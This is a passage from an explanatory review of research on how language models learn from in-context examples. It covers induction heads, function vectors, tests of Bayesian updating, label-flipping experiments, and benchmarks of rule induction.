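1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Kowal" now contains the information that "Marta" came before.
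2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. This leads it to "Kowal".
3. The later head, which is the induction head, raises the probability of "Kowal" as the next token.

The mechanism also works on random sequences of tokens, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues named it "by analogy to inductive reasoning" because it uses one case of B following A to predict that B will follow A again.

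An induction head goes from one particular case to another, which is transduction, so its name is not evidence that a model infers rules. In the earlier prompt, [2, 5, 9] gives 2, [1, 8, 4] gives 1 and [6, 3, 7] gives 6, and the new input is [8, 2, 5]. The word "gives" has been followed by 2, 1 and 6, so at the last "gives" a literal induction head would favour those three numbers, but the right answer is 8. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have a fuzzier version, which matches tokens that are similar but not identical. That would resemble the nearest-neighbour method.

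"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers. Early in training, induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved sharply, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The paper defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing predictions of the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. A model can improve on this measure just by reusing names and phrases from earlier in the text.

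### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as giving the opposite of a word and found a mechanism that is closer to representing a rule.

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts where the demonstrated outputs are in random order, so that there is no relation to find. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
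3. Repeat this for every head and over many tasks, and select the few heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they used ten of its 448 heads.
4. Add up the recorded averages of the selected heads for the task. The sum is the function vector.

They then gave the model a new word with no demonstrations and added the function vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. Averaged over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. The test used only items that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in running text. When a sentence about a word broke off after "means", GPT-J continued with the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with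 it.

The model evidently holds some representation of the task that is separate from the particular examples and still works in a different context. Reuse and transfer were two of the signs of holding a rule on the psychological standard, so this is better evidence of induction than copying is. But a function vector has much less effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers computations there rather than doing the task itself. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference that one part of a computer program uses to call a function defined elsewhere. The ability to find opposites was already in the weights, so function vectors support the view that demonstrations can select a rule, but are little evidence that a model can propose one.

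In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms by disabling each kind of head in 12 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and measuring few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks. Some heads score fairly high on both mechanisms, so when the researchers disabled one kind, they spared the strongest examples of the other. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size.

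Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models when measured as Olsson and colleagues did, by comparing late and early tokens. The teams therefore disagree largely because they measured different things. The two mechanisms may also be related. In seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads, and none had changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

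Induction heads remain important when the task consists of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, disabling these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. In-context learning probably has no single mechanism, and a model may use something like a rule for one prompt and copying for the next.

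### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

The Bayesian account makes predictions about a model's answers, so researchers can test it without knowing the mechanism. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If Z₁, Z₂, … are the observations, then for every k

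P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Under the martingale property, a learner that has seen n observations must make the same forecast for the next one as for any later one. If it fills in the observations in between with its own guesses, its forecast must stay the same on average, because the guesses contain no new information.

For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and a learner considers every bias equally probable. After the first flip lands heads, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the second. Now suppose the learner imagines the second flip before forecasting the third. It imagines heads with probability 2/3, which raises its forecast of heads to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. Its average forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before it imagined the flip.

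Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might ask a language model to predict the other 50 results many times, and stop the trial early if the drug seems to be failing. If the model's forecasts drift as it processes results it made up, the decision will depend partly on evidence that doesn't exist.

The experiments used Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all of them now old. In the coin-like task, each model saw 50 zeros and ones and then generated more. Over 25 generated digits, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 digits, departures were more frequent. With numbers from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the property. In a task about symptoms and diseases, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested,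 and both clearly departed from it.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more data. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

They acknowledge that small errors can build up over a long sequence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore concentrated on short sequences, and the departures on the bell-curve and symptom tasks occurred even in those.

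A reply, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), accepts that such failures refute an exact match with Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's total prediction error over a sequence can still be close to that of a Bayesian learner. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average score alone doesn't show that a model is Bayesian. In the earlier experiments it reviews, capable transformers stayed close to Bayesian predictions on the families of functions they had trained on, but not elsewhere. Incoherent forecasts may also be correctable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that they behave like those of a coherent Bayesian learner.

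The martingale test is better at refuting exact Bayesian updating than at detecting induction. A predictor that always gave heads a probability of one half, whatever the data, would pass it. A model whose probabilities drifted slightly could fail it and still rank the right rule as most likely. The results are therefore evidence against treating a language model's probabilities as rational degrees of belief, but they don't show whether the model finds the rule.

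### Narrow rules and simple rules in practice

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested the size principle with a game like the example with 2, 4 and 8. They told a model that a program had produced certain numbers, then asked, for each number from 1 to 100, whether the program would also produce it. They compared the answers with 33 possible rules and with the judgements of 606 people from an earlier experiment. (Their powers-of-two rule includes 1, so it covers seven numbers.) As people see more numbers, their answers come to match the narrowest rule that fits.

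The five models, which included Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, showed little of this when they answered directly from a plain description of the game. Llama-3-8B said "yes" to 85% of the questions, while people said "yes" to 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four numbers. Results were similar for a version with cities, where the rules were categories such as "European cities" or "capitals".

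GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly about the properties of single numbers, such as whether 2 is even, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the relevant properties of every number in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers became consistent with people's. Worked examples with a short line of reasoning had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but the weaker models benefited less reliably from either method. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models need access to the candidate rules before they favour the narrow ones.

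Of the three steps described earlier, GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble proposing candidate rules than choosing among them. But the lists of properties may also have made choosing easier. They covered the number in question as well as the examples, so a model could have done well by saying "yes" only when their properties largely overlapped, without comparing any rules.

The size principle works through the likelihood, whereas a preference for simple rules usually enters a Bayesian account through the prior, as it did in Solomonoff's. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models find the simplest explanation of a set of facts. Each puzzle describes a tree of invented categories, such as "wumpus", but leaves out some of the general statements. The model is also given observations and has to supply the missing statements that would explain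 them. The number of levels in the tree controls the difficulty.

They illustrate their scoring with real animals. The simplest explanation in the example is "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals", and each statement helps to explain three observations. Another answer replaces the statement about rodents with separate ones about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. It also explains every observation, but its five statements are used ten times in total, or twice each on average. Dividing two by the simplest explanation's three gives a quality score of 2/3, or 0.67. The longer answer also doesn't predict that a hamster, another rodent, will be hairy.

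With one missing statement and the simplest trees, every model scored above 80%, both for explaining the observations and for finding the simplest explanation. Several missing statements made the task much harder. When tree height increased from one to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for all the models in that comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. On the tallest trees, all of these models explained the observations at least 20% of the time but hardly ever found the simplest explanation.

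Sun and Saparov also tried adding eight demonstrations with worked solutions. On the taller trees, demonstrations using trees of the same height increased the share of simplest explanations, but demonstrations using the easiest trees made no significant difference. The reasoning model o3 and the newer GPT-5.4 did consistently better than Llama 3. On low trees, their accuracy at explaining the observations was often close to perfect, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and their success at finding it fell faster as the trees got taller.

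Some of the mistakes were errors of logic, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals". In others, a model copied a name from the demonstrations that didn't occur in the puzzle it was solving. Models also sometimes gave an observation as its own explanation, which fits the evidence perfectly but can't be used to predict anything else.

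## Does the model learn a new rule or recognise one from training?

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a review without a label. A model could label the last review correctly without using how the earlier reviews were labelled. The reviews and the two words are enough to show that the task is to judge sentiment, and the model may have learned how to do that in pre-training. If demonstrations mainly select a task the model already knows, changing which label goes with which review should have little effect on its answers, whereas if the model learns the relation from the pairs, its answers should change with them.

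With correct labels, both views predict the same answers. Researchers have therefore tried random, reversed and meaningless labels. They have also trained small networks on known sets of tasks, so they would know which tasks were new.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with labels drawn at random. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models generally still did better than with no demonstrations.

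Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Under the usual way of scoring answers, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the correct set. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Models given only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. MetaICL, a small model with extra training specifically for in-context learning, kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification when they paired random sentences with random labels.

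Min and colleagues concluded that these models "do not learn new tasks at test time", if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the prompt. They allowed that the models did learn in a looser sense, by adapting to the format and the kind of text. From their results, they also predicted that in-context learning may fail on tasks whose input-label relation the model did not already pick up in pre-training.

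Some effects were larger than the averages. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from the pairs. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the demonstrations don't consistently support any other rule. A model that strongly prefers the usual meaning of "positive" could take every label into account and still keep that meaning.

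### Flipped and meaningless labels

Reversing every label is a stricter test, because all the demonstrations then fit the reversed rule and none fit the usual one. Another test uses labels with no relevant meaning. The table shows the answers each view predicts for a new, favourable review.

| Labels | "A joy to watch" | "Dull and far too long" | Recognition alone | Learning from the pairs alone |
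|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | either | either | positive | no rule to find |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Abstract | 0 | 1 | a guess | 0 |

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran both tests on five families of models, with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed flipped demonstrations would score below 50%. OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped. Small models' scores hardly changed, and even the largest original GPT-3 model dropped only to about chance.

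The large models had therefore learned something from the pairs that contradicted their training, but they followed the reversed rule less reliably than the usual one. If text-davinci-002 had followed the reversed rule as accurately as the usual one, it would have scored 9.7%.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, large models also lost much less accuracy than small ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions improved results with "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version. But with flipped labels, the fine-tuned models never fell clearly below chance, whereas a version of PaLM without this training scored as low as 31%. Fine-tuning apparently made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to give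 a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the flipped-label test on LLaMA and Falcon, two families of models with public weights. When these models could do the task, flipping the labels usually made their results significantly worse. The random-label finding therefore does not hold for in-context learning in general.

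### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes names and measured them separately. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels in the prompt but not their pairing:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

A model that relied only on recognition would give the same answer if the labels were shuffled among the demonstrations. In task learning, the model picks up the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, so shuffling the labels would affect its answer.

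They measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract ones, such as numbers. They reassigned the numbers for every prompt, because even "0" had negative connotations for the models. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or demonstrations were added. Even models with 350 million parameters scored about 5 to 10 points above chance from eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from more demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the normal prompt.

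Tasks with abstract labels can require little new learning. If a model can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the prompt only has to show whether 0 or 1 stands for "favourable". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might map the new symbols back onto concepts from pre-training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. Abstract labels also helped less on inference between sentences, where the underlying distinction is harder.

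Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the ability to recognise a task from training and the ability to learn a new one compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. When they combined two small models adaptively, the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters.

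### A theory in which the prompt identifies the task

Wies and colleagues showed that recognition could be enough for in-context learning, using a version of the PAC definition. As in the model of Xie and colleagues, pre-training text is a mixture from hidden sources, here called tasks, and the prompt contains k demonstrations of one of them. In-context learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

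error of the model's answers − lowest possible error ≤ ε

The same frozen model has to achieve this for every task in the class, once k and the number of pre-training examples are large enough. They proved that the required numbers grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Unlike the earlier theorem, theirs covers a finite number of demonstrations and allows for imperfect pre-training.

The proof assumes that the tasks are distinguishable, that texts separated by a line break are nearly independent within each task, and that every token has some minimum probability under every task. Without this minimum, an oddly formatted prompt could have probability zero, and the model's prediction would be meaningless. Under these conditions, each demonstration shifts the weights on the tasks towards the one that produced it, much as in the Bayesian account.

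Small errors remain in the weights and in pre-training, but they do little harm. If the correct answer is much more probable than the alternatives, a small error doesn't change which answer is most probable. If two answers are almost equally probable, even the best possible predictor will often be wrong, so choosing the slightly less probable one adds little to the error rate.

The theorem also requires every task to have a probability of at least some constant c in the training mixture. Since the probabilities add up to one, there can be at most 1/c tasks, and the prompt's task must be among them. Like the earlier theory, this one covers only the choice among familiar tasks, so it is not evidence that models cannot learn new rules.

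### How many training tasks are enough?

An experimenter who trains a small network can control exactly which tasks are in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear functions of eight numbers. They drew M lists of coefficients at random, each defining one function, and trained a transformer only on prompts that used one of these M functions, with some noise added to the outputs. They then tested it on functions with new coefficients.

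They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One considers only the M training functions, and weights the function with coefficients wᵢ in proportion to

exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible predictor for the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. It is the best predictor if any coefficients are possible and they follow a bell curve.

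For example, suppose that training contained only y = x and y = 4x, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. Both examples fit y = 3x, which gives 30 for the input 10. The predictor limited to the training functions puts almost all its weight on y = 4x, which fits better than y = x, and predicts 40. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 28.6.

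With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the predictor restricted to those functions, doing very well on them and poorly on new ones. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. More training on the same functions made it more like the restricted predictor when the number of functions was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, this left its error on the training tasks slightly higher than the lowest possible.

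The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible functions grows exponentially. So the transformer evidently didn't succeed just because each new function was close to one from training. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. Their transformer still behaved like a Bayesian learner, but its prior covered a much wider range of functions than its training data did.

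Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that a small number of training tasks is enough for a simpler network, with a single layer of linear attention. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses another measure of task diversity and describes a similar transition, from a solution that works only within the training distribution to one that also works outside it. Nobody knows how diverse ordinary text is by such measures, because it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them.

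### What kind of data makes a model use its context?

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of training data makes a network use the prompt to predict an output, when it could often use its weights instead. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so the network had to rely on the sequence.

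In-context learning improved when there were many different characters and when they appeared in bursts (several times in one sequence and rarely elsewhere). It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more. Language has similar properties, since an article may repeat a name that is rare elsewhere and many words have several meanings. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects in a minimal network made only of attention layers.

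Changes that improved in-context learning mostly made the network worse at memorising labels. The network did both well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with the kth most common appearing about 1/k times as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn in context when trained on the same data, although they had done so with the artificial text of Xie and colleagues.

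A network can pass Chan and colleagues' test just by finding the earlier characters that look like the new one and copying their label, which is again the nearest-neighbour method. The experiments therefore show when a network learns to use its prompt, but provide little evidence about whether it infers a rule from the prompt.

### Functions of an unfamiliar kind

A linear function with new coefficients is still linear. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, then tested them on a different kind of function from the one they were trained on. Given enough demonstrations of a quadratic function, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as well as an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. It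 had found the best linear approximation, but no linear function fits a quadratic well.

They also trained a transformer on all three kinds and gave it functions of four other kinds, such as cubic ones. In each case, its error was close to that of whichever single-kind transformer did best. For a simplified setting in which the training tasks are clusters of similar linear functions, they analysed how the demonstrations change the relative weights of two training tasks, A and B:

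new weight of A / new weight of B = (old weight of A / old weight of B) × exp(Ψ₁ + Ψ₂)

Ψ₁ depends on which task's training inputs look more like those in the prompt, and Ψ₂ depends on which task's function fits the demonstrated outputs better. Under mild assumptions, a lower error on the demonstrations counts in a task's favour even if the true function is neither A nor B.

This gives another explanation of the results with abstract labels. The model may use a familiar function to find the demonstrations that resemble the new input, and then copy their label. In a simulation of this process, transformers handled unseen labels better when they had been trained on more varied labels. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the underlying linear function with a quadratic one, more varied labels no longer helped.

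They obtained a similar result with Llama-3-8B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. They used a random linear function to assign each of the vectors that represent its tokens to one of ten labels. Even with hundreds of demonstrations, the model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did far better when it could look up the same token earlier in the prompt. A GPT-2-style transformer trained specifically on the classification task did learn it, so the task is possible for this type of network.

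The Llama test is hard because a random function of a token's vector has no obvious meaning in terms of words, so the labels would look arbitrary to a person. Failing it is therefore weak evidence about how models handle rules that people can state. The experiments with small transformers are more informative, because the functions were simple and the training tasks were known. They also fit the finding by Raventós and colleagues that a transformer can generalise to new functions within a family and still fail on functions outside it.

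### Invented languages

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a much richer family of rules. Each rule was a randomly generated machine with up to about a dozen states. Each state had one to four possible symbols, and the one the machine printed determined its next state. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the network had to predict each next symbol. The test machines were different from the training machines, so the network could not have memorised them.

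Transformers did clearly better than the other types of network tested. With enough training data, they also predicted the next symbol more accurately than two standard methods, one that tries to reconstruct the machine and a 3-gram model. The 3-gram model finds earlier places in the prompt where the last two symbols occurred and counts which symbols came next.

Suppose a machine prints x, x, x, y over and over. After two x's, a 3-gram model gives x and y equal probabilities, because each has followed "x x" half the time. A learner that had worked out the machine would track the machine's position in the cycle and predict the next letter correctly. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from the 3-gram model's and 0.36 from the true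 probabilities. They were closer still, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only the counts of short sequences.

Inside another transformer trained on this task, the team found attention heads that match the last two symbols to earlier occurrences and attend to what followed them, a longer-range version of induction heads. These heads did not seem to pick out symbols that the machine had printed in the same state. The transformer's activations did contain some information about the states, and more than other networks' activations did, so it may have done somewhat more than counting. Still, most of its success on unfamiliar languages seems to come from good statistics about short sequences. The transformer meets the low-error standard for learning, but is well short of identifying the machine.

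### Rules in DNA letters

Evo2 is a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. Its training data contained no English labels or worked exercises, so it is useful for studying in-context learning that doesn't depend on familiar tasks. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 rules that turn one eight-digit binary string into another. They built the rules from 30 basic operations, such as reversing the string or outputting its most common digit, used singly or in pairs. They wrote the two binary digits as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2, and as two random decimal digits for Qwen3, a family of language models. An answer counted only if all eight positions were correct.

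In both model families, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, the two larger Evo2 models scored above 40% and Qwen3-14B scored about 35%. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt scored lower and did not improve with more demonstrations.

High scores on some of the rules could come from copying. If only one input digit affects the output, most demonstrations with a similar input already have the right output. But the rule that flips every digit gives each input a different output, and the new input is never among the demonstrations, so no demonstration contains the right answer. The largest Evo2 model got five out of eight trials right on this rule, while Qwen3-14B got none right. Eight trials are very few for any single rule, but Evo2's successes must involve more than copying a whole demonstrated output.

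The comparison with Qwen3 needs care because the model's results depend heavily on the prompt's format. Qwen3-14B got only one trial in eight right when the rule was to repeat the input unchanged, though it can easily do this when the prompt uses arrows and line breaks. Using actual 0s and 1s also greatly improved its results, even though the rule was the same. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model having seen similar exercises in training.

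They regard the results as direct evidence of task learning, because the rules don't rely on the meaning of words. That seems right for relations between the strings in a prompt, but the operations may not have been new to Evo2, which did best at copying and at local changes. DNA contains many repeated sequences, so pre-training would have rewarded copying.

### New combinations of familiar parts

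Thirty operations give 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 ordered sequences of three, although some of these amount to the same rule. A model could learn all 30 operations in pre-training without encountering most of the combinations. If it then finds one of those unseen combinations from demonstrations, the operations are familiar, but the rule as a whole is new and the model has to search for it.

The distinction between learning and recognition is therefore clear only at the extremes. Choosing between "first" and "smallest" may be pure recognition, while learning an operation that no combination of known ones can produce would be learning in the strongest sense. Most rules that people infer from examples lie in between. For these, it is more useful to ask which parts the model already has and how many it can combine at once. A Bayesian learner can also work this way if its prior covers combinations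 of known parts as well as known tasks. It then proposes a candidate rule by assembling it from those parts.

The evidence on rules that combine operations is mixed. One rule in the Evo2 study flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero. The largest Evo2 model got seven of eight trials right on this rule, and Qwen3-14B got two. The Evo2 model got three right and Qwen3-14B got none when the rule was to move every digit one place to the left, with the first going to the end, and then flip them all.

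Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B demonstrations in which the output was the opposite of a word, spelled backwards. Similar tests used capitals and translations. The model seldom gave the right answer and was more likely to spell the original word backwards. It had to do both steps before writing its first letter. It may not have found the combined rule, or it may have found the rule but been unable to carry out both steps at once.

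## Does a correct answer mean the model has found the rule?

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. If the rule is "take the first item", a model that has wrongly inferred "take the smallest item" will still answer 3 for the list [3, 7, 4]. A model can also find the right rule and misapply it, as Llama-3-8B may have done with opposites spelled backwards. To tell such cases apart, researchers test the same rule on many inputs, ask the model to state the rule, or have a program apply the rule the model stated.

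### One right answer or all of them

In most datasets of this kind, each task has one rule, a few demonstrations and several test items. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, scored such tasks in two ways. Let a(τ) be the share of test items that the model gets right on task τ, and let N be the number of tasks. Then

raw accuracy = (1/N) Σ a(τ)

task accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[a(τ) = 1]

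where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Raw accuracy gives credit for every correct item, while task accuracy counts only the tasks on which every item is correct.

Suppose each task has ten test items and a model's raw accuracy is 63.5%. If, on each task, the model either applied the rule perfectly or got every item wrong, its task accuracy (the share of tasks with all ten items right) would also be 63.5%. If it instead had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each item right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of tasks.

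These are close to the figures for a recent test based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in this style, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and checked by hand that the demonstrations left no doubt about the rule. The best raw accuracy was 63.5%, by the reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B, but even the best model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

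That is far more than independent luck would produce, so the model must often be doing something consistent across the items of a task. It is also far less than the raw accuracy of 63.5%, so on many tasks the model solved some grids and failed others that follow the same rule. Some of these failures may be slips in applying the rule, since a model that found every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Task accuracy is a stricter test than raw accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it.

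### Right answers without the right rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, tested the two abilities separately on the same demonstrations. Their rules change a list of digits by adding some of the items together, copying items, multiplying them and adding a constant, overwriting them with a constant, or swapping them. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. In one test the model had to state the rule, and in the other it had to give the output for a new list. With five demonstrations, the scores were as follows, in per cent:

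| Model | 3 digits: rule | 3 digits: answer | 5 digits: rule | 5 digits: answer | 8 digits: rule | 8 digits: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 68 | 58 | 63 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 68 | 35 | 58 | 33 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44 | 79 | 22 | 65 | 24 | 46 |

The models answered correctly more often than they stated the rule correctly, except for GPT-4 on the longest lists. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 on lists of five, at 43 percentage points. It also appeared in most tests where Li and colleagues presented the same kinds of rule as everyday problems (such as trading goods), Python functions or strings of letters. They concluded that language models are "poor rule-based" reasoners, whose correct answers mostly don't depend on a correct rule.

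An answer may be easier to guess than a rule. To check whether the models were guessing, Li and colleagues gave them three demonstrations and changed one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score for stating the rule fell from 50% to 13%, and its score for answers fell from 66% to 15%. Claude 3.5's scores fell from 37% to 7% and from 65% to 22%, respectively. Lucky guesses would not have depended so heavily on the demonstrations. The drop also suggests that GPT-4o wasn't relying only on copying the closest demonstration. A model that did so would have used the altered one about a third of the time, but GPT-4o lost about three quarters of its correct answers.

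Li and colleagues also added demonstrations one at a time and recorded when the model first got the rule right and when it first got the answer right. In most of the 100 cases, the model got the answer right first. They took this as further evidence that the answer didn't depend on the rule. But an ideal reasoner would often get the answer first too, because the rules that fit the demonstrations so far may all give the same output for the new input.

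In their comparison of prompts, GPT-4o got 76% of the new lists right when it answered directly. When the prompt told it to write down a rule and then apply it, its rules were correct as often as before, 46% of the time, but only 56% of its answers were correct. GPT-4o had evidently been getting some of its direct answers by a method that worked better than following the rules it could write down.

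### Leaning on nearby demonstrations

Li and colleagues suggest that this method relies on demonstrations similar to the new input. They measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference at any position:

d(x, t) = maxₖ |xₖ − tₖ|

For example, [3, 3, 7] is at distance 1 from [3, 4, 7]. They then gave GPT-4o lists of five digits and controlled how far the demonstrations were from the test list. With five demonstrations, it got 66% right when they were chosen at random, 84% when every demonstration was within distance 1, and 49% when every demonstration differed from the test list by more than 1 at every position. With eight demonstrations, the figures were 76%, 86% and 61%.

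Nearby demonstrations help, but the model does more than copy them. Under the rule above, the output for [3, 3, 7] is [10, 10, 7], and copying it for [3, 4, 7] would give a wrong answer. To answer correctly, the model has to raise two of the numbers in that output by one, which means it has learned something about how the output depends on the input. It also answered most of the lists correctly when given eight demonstrations, none of them close.

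What the model learns seems to work best on inputs similar to those it has just seen. When a model with nearby demonstrations got a test list right, Li and colleagues tested it on other lists that followed the same rule. In some settings it got more than 90% of the lists closest to the test list right, but its accuracy across the full range of lists could be as low as about half. Accuracy also fell when the demonstrations and the test item came in different forms, such as lists and everyday problems. If the model had learned the rule in an abstract form, it should have been able to apply it in both cases.

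*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found a closer connection between rules and answers in models that handle images. On two benchmarks, the models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. The two findings are compatible because a generally better model may improve at both stating rules and answering. A comparison between models therefore can't show whether a particular answer came from a rule.

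### A different rule that fits

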